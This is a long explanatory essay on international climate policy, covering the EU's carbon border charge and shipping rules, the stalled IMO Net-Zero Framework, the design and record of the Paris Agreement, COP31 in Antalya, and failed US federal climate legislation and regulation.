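The political dispute is mainly about fairness. Developing countries argue that CBAM makes their producers pay a rich country's carbon price, contrary to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. They also cite Article 3.5 of the UN climate convention, under which climate measures should not be a means of arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The EU replies that it charges importers no more than its own producers. This reply answers the accusation of discrimination better than the complaint about responsibility, because CBAM makes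 no exception for the poorest countries and the EU keeps the revenue. The ozone treaty also restricts trade, but through rules its members agreed on together.

The argument continued at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that many developing countries thought the draft final decision did too little about trade measures such as CBAM, but were willing to accept it. Chatterjee and Kung say the decision collapsed mainly because the EU insisted on mentioning the transition away from fossil fuels. Separate talks on how climate policies affect other countries' economies also ended without agreement. Chatterjee and Kung wrote for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually takes the side of developing countries, and they rely partly on unnamed sources.

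CBAM has therefore probably led some countries to introduce carbon prices sooner. There is no sign so far that it has brought a common limit on emissions closer, and it has given developing countries a grievance against the EU, which argues most strongly for such a limit.

### Ships that call at European ports

The EU added shipping to the ETS in 2024. Shipping companies must surrender allowances for all emissions on voyages between European ports, and for half of those on voyages between Europe and the rest of the world. The obligation covered 40 per cent of these emissions for 2024 and 70 per cent for 2025, and covers all of them from 2026. It applies to large ships under any flag, and a company that repeatedly fails to surrender enough allowances can lose access to EU ports.

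The EU charges for half of each international voyage, so the country at the other end can price the rest if it wishes. This may help explain why the rule did not provoke a revolt like the airlines', although the EU also introduced it while the IMO was working on a global price.

Ships can avoid part of the charge more easily than factories can. A container ship from Shanghai to Hamburg could stop in Morocco, so that only the short last leg counted as a voyage to Europe. EU law already disregards stops at certain nearby ports where transfers between ships make up more than 65 per cent of container traffic. The Commission now proposes to lower that threshold to 50 per cent and extend the charge to some smaller ships.

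If the IMO adopts a global carbon price, the Commission would have to review the EU's rules within 18 months. It could then propose that companies surrender fewer allowances for emissions on which they already pay the IMO. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants an IMO price to replace regional charges.

### The Net-Zero Framework

International shipping produces nearly 3 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the members of the International Maritime Organization set a goal of net-zero emissions by about 2050, with cuts of at least 20 per cent by 2030 and 70 per cent by 2040 compared with 2008. In 2025 they drafted the Net-Zero Framework, which was to be the main means of reaching that goal.

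The framework regulates the greenhouse gases emitted per unit of energy in a ship's fuel, including those from producing the fuel. It sets two targets for ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage, both measured against the average fuel of 2008. The easier "base target" requires a cut of 4 per cent in 2028, rising to 30 per cent in 2035. The stricter target starts at 17 per cent and rises to 43 per cent. Ships that miss a target must buy "remedial units", at prices fixed for the first three years:

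- Emissions between the two targets cost $100 a tonne, known as Tier 1.
- Emissions above the base target cost $380 a tonne, known as Tier 2.

A ship that emits 100,000 tonnes in 2028, using fuel exactly as polluting as the 2008 average, would pay $380 for each of the 4,000 tonnes above the base target, or $1.52 million. It would also pay $100 for each of the 13,000 tonnes between the targets, or $1.3 million, and nothing for the other 83,000 tonnes. The total of $2.82 million averages about $28 per tonne emitted, but the owner would save $380 a tonne on the first cuts.

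A ship that beats the stricter target earns surplus units, which its owner can sell to the owners of dirtier ships. The trade magazine Riviera reported that DNV, which certifies ships, expected most owners to use just enough clean fuel to reach the base target and then pay the $100 price. The money would go into a fund to reward ships that use very clean fuels and to help developing countries. The framework doesn't cap total emissions, so they could still rise if trade grew faster than fuels became cleaner.

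The IMO has powers that the UN climate talks lack. Its members can amend MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, by a two-thirds majority of the parties voting. An amendment takes effect automatically unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's shipping tonnage, object. A government that supports an amendment does not have to win a new ratification vote at home, the obstacle that stopped Kyoto in the US Senate. Ports can also inspect foreign ships and detain those that break the rules. A carbon price adopted through MARPOL would therefore be enforceable almost everywhere, but only for shipping.

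On 11 April 2025 an IMO committee approved the draft framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The US delegation had already left the talks. Pacific island states, which had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions, regarded the framework as a weak compromise, and several abstained.

Formal adoption was due in October. Before the meeting, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed on 17 October by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Greece and Cyprus, two EU members with large shipping industries, abstained.

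The vote does not show how many states opposed a carbon price, since some may just have wanted more time. But the framework had won 80 per cent of the votes cast for or against it in April, and six months later its supporters could not keep it on the agenda. DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025) gave March 2028 as the new earliest date for entry into force.

### The London meeting of December 2026

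Nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework at the IMO's spring session in 2026. Afterwards, Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez said the talks were "back on track" (IMO, *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus*, 2026), but the United States claimed to speak for a "silent majority" against the framework (Blenkey, *More to MEPC 84 than NZF*, Marine Log). Members provisionally reserved 4 December for a vote on adoption.

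A working group in late November ended without an agreed text. Most of the states that spoke still supported the two targets and the central fund, according to University College London researchers cited in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). A minority, mainly oil producers, wanted a single target. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations also argued that the relevant part of MARPOL does not allow mandatory payments.

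The committee used 4 December for ordinary business, and no vote took place. Dominguez explained that forcing a decision could have made it harder to agree on the detailed rules that have to follow. The members did agree on an outline for a new text, which differs from the framework in several ways:

- A single target would replace the two at first and split into two later. The outline gives neither the date of the split nor the level of the targets.
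- A company that misses its target could invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into the fund, and could earn a return on the investment. Saudi Arabia and Iraq were among the countries behind the idea.
- The rules would enter into force in 2029, with the first compliance period starting on 1 January 2030, two years later than under the original plan.

The investment option could undermine the whole system. A shipowner who buys a profitable stake in a fuel plant has hardly been penalized, and owners would have little reason to choose projects in poor island states. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) quotes a delegate who complained that "no one really knows how it is supposed to work".

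Negotiations resume in April 2027. Dominguez has made clear that they will concern the new text, not the framework approved in 2025, according to Gao's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*. Even the weaker version may not win enough votes. Tonga fears that the remaining differences will prove "insurmountable", and Tuvalu has spoken of taking its case to the International Court of Justice. Delay also has a lasting effect, because owners are still ordering oil-burning ships and large ships operate for about 25 years.

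The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames "a handful of countries" for the deadlock and notes that most members supported the core of the framework. The October 2025 vote suggests that these countries could not have blocked the framework alone. They had no veto, and the delay passed because enough other governments voted for it after the American threats. In the airline dispute, large countries had put pressure on the EU as a whole, whereas at the IMO the United States could threaten governments one at a time, and many of them were far more vulnerable than the EU.

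The EU's own charge on ships seems to have had little influence on this outcome. The United States and Saudi Arabia object to any mandatory carbon price on shipping, so they would probably have opposed the framework even if the EU had never acted. The charge does give shipowners a reason to want a global rule, since many would prefer a single worldwide price to several regional ones. The International Chamber of Shipping was disappointed that the December meeting did not reach a final agreement. Ships that call at European ports still pay the EU's price.

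## The Paris Agreement: targets that each country sets for itself

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country decides how far to limit its own emissions, and the others can only review and criticise its choice. This is known as pledge and review. Nearly every government accepted it in Paris, although a UN conference in Copenhagen had refused to adopt much the same arrangement six years earlier.

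### Copenhagen

Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on what would follow Kyoto's first period. The EU and many developing countries wanted another treaty with negotiated, legally binding targets for rich countries. President Obama, in his first year in office, wanted an agreement that he could join without the Senate's approval. His negotiators proposed that all countries, rich and poor, choose their own non-binding targets and let others review their progress.

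As the talks broke down, Obama reached a deal after midnight with Brazil, South Africa, India and China. The twelve-paragraph Copenhagen Accord provided for a list in which countries would enter their own targets. The full conference could adopt it only by consensus. Several delegations refused, so the conference "took note" of it instead.

Milkoreit (2019) writes in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* that other delegations thought the accord unfair because it abandoned the long-standing expectation that rich countries would act first and do more. They also doubted that voluntary promises would reduce emissions, and they resented a text that five governments had written in private. Ian Fry, who represented the Pacific state of Tuvalu, was furious.

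The United States was also poorly placed to ask other countries to trust voluntary promises. It had shaped the Kyoto Protocol, signed it and then abandoned it, and after eleven months in office Obama had few domestic results to show. But governments formally adopted most of the Copenhagen Accord's content at Cancún in 2010, and a year later in Durban they began negotiating a new agreement for all countries.

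### How pledges became acceptable

Obama pursued the same kind of agreement for the next six years. Milkoreit explains this with Putnam's two-level game. After Clinton negotiated a treaty that the Senate would not accept, Obama looked for an agreement that would not need its approval. Todd Stern, the chief US negotiator, said in 2009, "We don't want the cart before the horse this time." A president can join an agreement without the Senate if its duties are procedural, repeat duties that the Senate has already accepted in the UNFCCC, or match existing US law. These conditions ruled out binding emission targets and binding promises of money for poorer countries.

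The harder task was to persuade other governments. In Milkoreit's account, three things changed between 2009 and 2015:

- The United States won over China. In November 2014 the two countries announced their national targets together, and after that it was hard to imagine an agreement that contradicted what the two largest emitters wanted.
- American negotiators worked on rules for reporting and review, to reassure countries that thought promises alone were worthless. An American and a Chinese official jointly led the working group on the subject.
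- US emissions fell, mainly because cheap gas replaced coal, and Obama introduced new rules for cars and power stations. These made his promises more believable, although they rested largely on presidential authority and a successor could reverse them.

Milkoreit also uses a theory by the political scientist Duncan Snidal to explain why two rivals cooperated. Snidal's "k-group" is the smallest group of countries that would each gain from acting together, even if no others did. For example, ten similar countries might each be able to spend $10 billion to prevent $30 billion of damage, spread evenly over the ten. If three of them act, each gets back $9 billion and loses $1 billion. If four act, each gets back $12 billion and gains $2 billion, so the k-group has four members. But the group is stable only if the other three would stop when one leaves. If they carried on, the country that left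 would gain $9 billion without spending anything, instead of a net $2 billion.

By Milkoreit's figures, China, the United States, the EU and India produced 25, 13, 10 and 7 per cent of global emissions in 2015, a total of 55 per cent. She treats this as enough for a k-group because Kyoto needed ratification by countries with 55 per cent of industrialised countries' emissions. But that threshold was a legal condition for entry into force, and it does not show how many countries would have to act before each of them gained. The theory is better at explaining why Obama needed China than at identifying the group that could make an agreement work.

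Senate opposition also explains only part of the outcome. China and India had refused binding limits at Kyoto, and Milkoreit notes that in 2009 China shared the American interest in avoiding them. A treaty with binding targets for all major emitters would therefore probably have failed even with Senate support. The Senate mattered more because it ruled out binding targets for rich countries alone, which the EU and many developing countries preferred. With both kinds of treaty ruled out, little was left except voluntary pledges.

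### What the agreement requires

Article 2 sets a common goal of keeping warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. No article divides the necessary cuts among countries. Their individual duties are mostly in Articles 4 and 13.

| Article | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Preparing, submitting and maintaining a national pledge | Binding ("shall") |
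| 4.2 | Domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" the pledge | Binding, but as a duty of conduct |
| 4.3 | A new pledge that goes beyond the last one and reflects the country's "highest possible ambition" | Disputed ("will") |
| 4.4 | Absolute emission cuts across the whole economy in developed countries | Recommendation ("should") |
| 4.9 | A pledge every five years | Binding ("shall") |
| 13.7 | Regular reports on emissions and on progress towards the pledge | Binding ("shall") |

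A country that misses its target has probably not broken the agreement if it reported honestly and made a serious effort. Countries can also avoid missing their targets by choosing easy ones.

Countries also choose the form of their pledge. Some promise to reduce total emissions, and others to reduce emissions per unit of economic output or to stay below a forecast. A pledge to cut emissions below a forecast can still allow them to rise. If a country emits 100 million tonnes now and predicts 160 million for 2035, a pledge of "30 per cent below the forecast" allows 112 million tonnes. Many poorer countries also make part of their pledge conditional on foreign aid.

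The Paris Agreement does not bind states to meet their targets, but Article 4.2 obliges them to take domestic measures. Milkoreit's description of Paris as a system "without binding mitigation obligations for anybody" is therefore too sweeping.

Every five years, beginning in 2023, governments compare their collective progress with the temperature goal in a "global stocktake". The review does not assign the shortfall to particular countries. The agreement's designers hoped that governments would see the shortfall and promise more in the next round.

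### "Shall" and "should"

One word in Article 4.4 nearly kept the United States out of the agreement. On 12 December 2015, the last day of the conference, the French hosts circulated a final text in which developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead with absolute targets for the whole economy. Earlier drafts had used "should". American lawyers noticed the difference, and Secretary of State John Kerry told Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister and chair of the conference, that the United States could not join an agreement with that wording. After a delay, a UN official read out the change back to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and Fabius then quickly declared the agreement adopted.

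The word "shall" in Article 4.4 would have created a new legal duty for the United States to have a particular kind of emission target. When the Senate approved the UNFCCC in 1992, its Foreign Relations Committee recorded its view that any later agreement on binding targets and timetables would need the Senate's consent. The final text used "should", which made the target a recommendation, so Obama could treat Paris as an executive agreement. Some Republicans still argued that he needed the Senate's consent, but the United States joined without a Senate vote in September 2016.

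China joined at the same time. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption, whereas the Kyoto Protocol had taken more than seven years.

The correction was a loss for developing countries, because Article 4.4 was the main place where the agreement still distinguished between the emission targets of rich and poor states. Developed countries are now only advised, not required, to take the lead.

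### A committee that cannot punish

Under Article 13, governments report every two years, with more flexibility for the poorest countries and small islands. Independent experts check the reports, and other governments can ask questions. The experts may point out that a country is missing its target, but they do not judge whether the target was high enough.

Article 15 sets up a twelve-member committee to promote compliance. The committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". If a country submits no pledge or fails to deliver a required report, the committee takes up the case on its own initiative. It can then talk to the government, help it look for money or expertise, recommend a plan, or publish a finding that the country has not met its obligation.

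The committee has no power over a country that submits a weak pledge on time or misses a strong one. It cannot impose even Kyoto's weak penalty, because countries receive no allocation under Paris that it could reduce. Milkoreit was surprised that President Trump decided to leave the agreement, since a government that wanted to do nothing could have stayed in it without consequences.

### Warming projections before and after Paris

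The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares national pledges with the temperature goal each year in its Emissions Gap Report. The October 2026 edition projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries fully deliver their latest pledges, and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Projections were 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, according to the UNEP findings in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*.

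More recent projections have gone both up and down. The abstract of UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives the figures for 2024 and 2025. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) is a separate assessment by independent researchers.

| Projection | If countries keep their pledges | On current policies |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
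| UNEP, 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.7°C |

A fall in projected warming from more than 3°C to 2.8°C or less would prevent a great deal of damage. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP believes the agreement played a key role in this fall. But the fall also has other causes, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement.

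One of these causes is technology. Since 2015, solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than analysts expected, according to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Germany's subsidies and China's mass production had made solar panels much cheaper before the Paris conference. The agreement may have encouraged further investment, but governments and companies also buy solar panels because they are cheap.

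Changes in method also affect the comparison. Updates to UNEP's methods accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement it reported in 2025. The outlook for pledges then worsened in 2026, mainly because the United States had left the agreement and UNEP had revised its estimates of past emissions. New pledges made almost no difference, according to The Brussels Times' *'Overshoot is not surrender'* (2026).

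The projection for current policies is the better test of what governments have done, because a government can improve the projection for pledges simply by making a promise. UNEP now estimates that fully delivering the pledges would reduce warming by only 0.2°C compared with current policies. Many governments also have a net-zero target, a promise that by a later date, often 2050, they will remove as much greenhouse gas as they emit. If they met those targets too, UNEP would expect 2.1°C of warming. The net-zero targets are the least reliable of these commitments, because most of the politicians who set them will have left office by the time they fall due.

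Global emissions have not yet clearly started to fall. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that they grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. In 2025 they were about 58.4 billion tonnes, almost the same as in 2024. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, but 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

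The new pledges would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. UNEP's scenario for staying below 2°C needs a cut of 24 per cent over the same period. A return to 1.5°C by the end of the century, after a peak of 1.7 to 1.8°C, would need a cut of 45 per cent. Even that would give only about a 50 per cent chance of success, and it would require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air.

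UNEP now estimates that emissions in 2035 under the most ambitious version of the pledges would be 16 billion tonnes a year above its 1.5°C scenario. With the scenario it used in 2025, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. The gap is smaller because UNEP changed its scenario, having concluded that the world can no longer avoid a substantial overshoot of 1.5°C.

Climate Action Tracker thinks that global climate action has essentially stalled for five years, with good and bad decisions cancelling each other out. Its warming projection for current policies ranges widely, from 2.2 to 3.4°C, so small annual changes in the central figure mean little. But neither assessment shows any sign that the latest round of pledges brought the steady increase in ambition that the agreement's designers hoped for.

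### The missed deadline

Countries were supposed to submit their pledges for 2035 by 10 February 2025. Only 13 of the 195 parties did so, according to a count by Carbon Brief at the time. The EU and China were among those that missed the deadline. The United States submitted its pledge on time but gave notice of withdrawal a few weeks later.

Many of the other countries were slow to follow. In its October 2026 report, more than a year and a half after the deadline, UNEP counted new pledges from only about two-thirds of all countries.

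Submitting a pledge is one of the few things the agreement clearly obliges a state to do. If most governments miss the deadline, peer pressure is unlikely to be very strong, and few are in a position to criticise the rest. Some governments may have needed the time to consult ministries and industry, however, and a late pledge can still be a good one.

### Experiments on pledges and shaming

Pledge and review relies on reputation. The idea is that governments will promise more, and keep their promises, because others are watching. It is hard to tell from actual pledges whether this works, since governments have many other reasons to act, but researchers can test the idea in experiments.

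In *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had volunteers play a game for money. Players could keep their money or contribute to a common good that benefited their whole group. Each group first chose a collective target. Each player then announced a nonbinding pledge before deciding how much to contribute. Some groups also had a review process, in which players could express approval or disapproval of one another's pledges or contributions.

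Players who knew that others would review their behavior improved their targets and pledges more than their contributions. Even where review raised average contributions, the increase was relatively small. This is a reason not to judge the Paris Agreement by the size of its pledges.

The players were individuals in a laboratory, with no voters, courts or ministries to hold them to a pledge. A government that announces a target may have to write it into law, and companies may invest on the assumption that it will last. The game leaves out these ways a pledge could have an effect, but it also leaves out obstacles such as elections and industrial lobbies, so it is hard to say whether the game makes pledge and review look less or more effective than it is.

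Tingley and Tomz (2022) used survey experiments to study how voters react to foreign criticism in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*. They gave national samples of Americans scenarios about US climate policy under the Paris Agreement, and randomly chose which respondents would read that foreign countries had criticised the United States. Any average difference in opinion between the groups should therefore be due to the criticism.

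Criticism from abroad increased support for complying with the agreement. The criticism worked best when the United States had partly kept its promise, and less well when it had done nothing. Even a government that had partly complied could weaken the effect by answering its critics. Democrats responded more strongly than Republicans, and criticism by allies was not significantly more effective than criticism by other countries.

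These results somewhat strengthen the case for Paris, because they show that foreign criticism need not provoke a nationalist backlash. But shaming was less effective against a government that did nothing, which is where it is most needed under the agreement. It also had less influence on supporters of the Republican Party, whose president has twice withdrawn the United States from the agreement. The experiments cover only one country and measure opinions just after people have read a short text. They don't show whether the shift in opinion lasts or changes what a government does.

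### The case for the agreement

The agreement's defenders can point first to its broad participation. Canada's environment minister estimated that Kyoto's second period would cover less than 13 per cent of global emissions. If countries with 13 per cent of emissions cut them by a fifth, global emissions fall by 2.6 per cent. A cut of only 5 per cent by every country would achieve almost twice as much. A weak agreement that nearly every country joins can therefore reduce global emissions more than a strict one with few members, provided that its members make some cuts.

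Wide membership also made the agreement less dependent on the United States. When Trump first announced a withdrawal in 2017, many governments publicly confirmed their commitment. Milkoreit expected the agreement to survive for this reason, but she warned that other countries might stay in and do less. Countries can join without committing to much because they choose their own targets, so the number of members is a poor measure of their effort.

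Some pledges have become much stronger. The EU first promised to cut its emissions by at least 40 per cent between 1990 and 2030, and in 2020 it raised this to 55 per cent. In its first pledge, in 2015, China promised, among other things, that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that its emissions per unit of economic output would fall by 60 to 65 per cent from 2005 levels, but it set no limit on its total emissions. Its pledge for 2035, to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak, is its first to promise an absolute reduction. Countries make new pledges every five years, which gives supporters of climate policy a regular occasion to demand more, although the latest round has changed the global outlook very little.

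A pledge can also become enforceable if a country writes it into national law. The EU's 2021 climate law made its 55 per cent target binding on the Union. In Germany, young people and others challenged a climate law that contained a target for 2030 but few rules for later years. In March 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court found part of the law unconstitutional because it left too much of the burden to later generations. The court used the Paris temperature goal to interpret the state's constitutional duty to protect the climate. Within months parliament raised the target for 2030 from a 55 per cent cut to a 65 per cent cut.

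Courts elsewhere have been less willing to rely on Paris. In February 2020 an English appeal court blocked the government's plan for a third runway at Heathrow because ministers had not taken the agreement into account, but the UK Supreme Court overturned the ruling that December. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030. An appeal court removed the target in 2024, although it agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions.

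The German case is good evidence that the agreement can affect national policy without an international penalty. But the case depended on a constitution that requires the state to protect the environment and a government that obeys its courts. Citizens of many large emitters have no comparable way to hold their governments to a pledge. National enforcement is also uneven because the governments most likely to write a target into law are those that already take it seriously.

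### The International Court of Justice on states' freedom to choose

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) concluded in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, that governments are not entirely free to decide the content of their pledges. Most governments had assumed they were. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state.

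The court held that a state does not satisfy Article 4 just by submitting a document. It read the requirements of progression and "highest possible ambition" as limits on a state's choice, despite the vague verb "will". Each pledge must be capable of contributing adequately to the agreement's temperature goal, and the pledges must together be capable of achieving it. The judges also treated 1.5°C as the main goal, because governments had agreed in later decisions to pursue it.

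States must act with due diligence, which means taking the measures that a responsible government could reasonably take. The court called this standard stringent because climate change is a serious threat. What a country must do depends on its past emissions, its level of development and its circumstances, so the court expects more from a rich country with large historical emissions than from a poor one.

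A state that breaches these duties commits a wrongful act under international law and may have to stop the conduct and repair the damage. To obtain compensation, an injured state would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful act and the harm. That link would be difficult to show for a single flood or drought, because many countries' emissions contribute to it.

The opinion brings Paris closer to a treaty with binding targets, but it gives no formula for calculating a country's share. A judge can more easily fault a government for weakening its pledge without a reason than decide whether a cut of 45 or 55 per cent is adequate. The 1.5°C standard has also become harder to apply since UNEP concluded that the world will exceed that level. A state that wants a binding judgment against another must bring a separate case, which the ICJ can usually hear only if both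 states have accepted its jurisdiction. The opinion is likely to matter most in national courts, where judges can use it to interpret domestic law.

### COP31 and the dispute over guidance

The next chance to define more precisely what a pledge must contain came at COP31 in Antalya in November 2026. Governments had postponed talks on the "features" of pledges in 2024. Chatterjee (2026), in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions*, describes how the talks resumed.

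The EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Canada and New Zealand wanted future pledges to be quantified and comparable. Small island states and the least developed countries agreed, arguing that nobody could otherwise assess each country's contribution. India, Egypt, the Arab and African groups and a bloc called the Like-Minded Developing Countries defended each state's right to design its own pledge.

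China, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, said that the agreement already contained enough guidance and that the talks should not renegotiate it. These countries also objected to rules that did not distinguish between rich and poor countries, and to a focus on emission cuts alone, when pledges could also cover adaptation to climate change and financial support. When others called for pledges in line with 1.5°C, Egypt replied that such a pledge had not been defined.

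Egypt had a point, since the ICJ had not supplied a definition either. But countries could provide comparable figures and still set different targets, and governments struggle to put informed pressure on one another without such figures. Stricter guidance would have made review more useful even if the pledges remained voluntary.

The two sides also disagreed about when to continue. Developed countries wanted to return to the matter at a UN session in June 2027, while several developing countries wanted to end it in Antalya. The conference reached no consensus, so under UN rules the item passes automatically to the next annual session.

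The broader political agreement also failed. The conference's Turkish and Australian leaders had drafted an "Antalya Pact" that reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and called for deep and rapid emission cuts, according to *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026). It also aimed for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035, but did not explicitly call for a transition away from fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the pact in the final hours.

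More than a hundred developing countries did not support the reference to fossil fuels that the EU demanded, according to Chatterjee and Kung. In the EU's view, a pact without that reference would have added little to what governments had already agreed. The conference takes decisions by consensus, so each side could block the other's text.

Delegates did adopt several narrower decisions, including one on support for countries hit by climate disasters. Around 80 countries also signed up to the electricity target outside the formal negotiations. The conference ended on 22 November, two days late, after the longest session in the history of UN climate talks.

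## US federal climate policy from 2009 to 2026: failed laws and reversed commitments

President Obama's negotiators wanted Congress to pass a climate law before the United States made another international promise, so that no president would again sign a treaty without the votes to carry it out. The prospects looked good in January 2009. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, and both main presidential candidates in 2008 had supported emissions trading. But Congress never passed a limit on emissions. Obama and Joe Biden relied on regulations and subsidies instead, and Donald Trump has since undone much of what they did.

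### The Waxman–Markey bill

The American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009 is usually called the Waxman–Markey bill, after its sponsors, the Democratic representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. It would have created a carbon market more than twice the size of the EU's. The cap would have covered about 85 per cent of US emissions by 2016. The cap would have fallen to 17 per cent below the 2005 level by 2020 and 83 per cent below it by 2050.

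The sponsors made the early years easy for industry. Companies would have received most of their allowances free, and they could have used up to 2 billion tonnes of offset credits a year, from projects such as planting forests. The cut for 2020 was only about 1 billion tonnes, so in theory companies could have met the cap without reducing their own emissions. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the bill to cost about $175 per household in 2020.

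The bill also addressed the complaint behind the Byrd–Hagel resolution, that foreign competitors would face no limit on emissions. From 2020, importers of goods such as steel and cement would have had to buy allowances, unless the goods came from very poor countries or from countries with comparable climate policies. The president could have waived the charge only if Congress agreed. Obama welcomed the bill but warned against sending protectionist signals. Some senators considered such a charge essential. In August 2009 ten Democrats, including Robert Byrd, wrote to Obama to demand protection for manufacturers in any climate law.

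The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats against, and it would have failed if four supporters had changed sides. In January 2010 the government promised under the Copenhagen Accord to cut emissions by about 17 per cent by 2020, "in conformity with anticipated U.S. energy and climate legislation". The government had planned to pass a law first, but its promise relied on a bill that only the House had approved.

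### Why the Senate never voted on a cap

The most promising attempt in the Senate came from John Kerry, the independent Joe Lieberman and the Republican Lindsey Graham. Graham withdrew in April 2010. In July Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up on a cap on emissions because he did not have the votes.

One obstacle was the filibuster, which lets opponents block most bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate. Democrats and their allies held 60 seats for only a few months, until a Republican won a special election in Massachusetts in January 2010. Several of their members from coal and manufacturing states also opposed a cap on emissions. The main way around the filibuster was a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority, but in April 2009 many Democrats had joined Republicans in a 67 to 31 Senate vote against using it for emissions trading.

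The recession is a weaker explanation. Unemployment was about 9.5 per cent when the House passed the bill and about the same when Reid gave up 13 months later. The weak economy gave members of both houses a reason to fear higher energy prices, so it does not explain why only the House passed a bill.

Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying over the bill, according to the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019). Meng and Rode used share prices and a betting market on the bill's chances to estimate how much each company stood to gain or lose, and then how lobbying affected the outcome. They conclude that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 per cent, because companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. This estimate depends on whether the bettors judged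 the odds well.

The political scientist Theda Skocpol blames campaign strategy in *Naming the Problem* (2013). Environmental groups worked out a plan with large companies, hoping that business support would bring in Republicans. But the groups had little organised support outside Washington, while conservative Tea Party activists threatened to unseat Republicans who compromised. Skocpol's account fits the collapse of Republican support well, but it explains less about Democrats from coal states, whom a larger grassroots campaign might not have persuaded.

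These explanations are compatible. A cap needed votes from nearly every Democrat or from several Republicans, so a modest loss of support in either party was enough to stop it.

### The Clean Power Plan and the Supreme Court

Without a new law, Obama turned to the Clean Air Act of 1970. In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), the Supreme Court had decided that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. Johansson (2026), in *GHG Standards Repeal*, explains the consequence: the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles if it finds that they contribute to pollution that endangers public health or welfare. The EPA made this "endangerment finding" in December 2009 and then set limits for cars and lorries. Its later rules on methane from oil and gas wells also relied on the finding, according to Carbon Brief's *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment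 finding' mean for climate action?*

The Clean Power Plan of August 2015 was supposed to cut carbon dioxide from power stations to 32 per cent below the 2005 level by 2030. Because a coal plant can reduce its emissions only slightly by becoming more efficient, the EPA based each state's target partly on "generation shifting", which means producing less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and solar. The plan was an important part of the case Obama's negotiators made in Paris for the US pledge to cut total emissions by 26 to 28 per cent by 2025.

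On 9 February 2016, less than two months after the Paris conference, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend the plan while lawsuits against it continued. The Court had never before blocked a national regulation that no lower court had reviewed. The plan never took effect, and Trump's EPA repealed it in 2019.

In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the EPA lacked the authority for the plan. The majority relied on the "major questions doctrine", under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Johansson notes that the ruling restricted generation shifting but did not forbid every limit on greenhouse gases from power stations.

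Power stations still reached the 32 per cent target by 2019, mainly because gas, wind and solar power had become cheap, so the suspension probably made little difference to emissions in those years. It did more damage to Obama's negotiating strategy, because other governments saw that an American promise could lose its legal basis within weeks.

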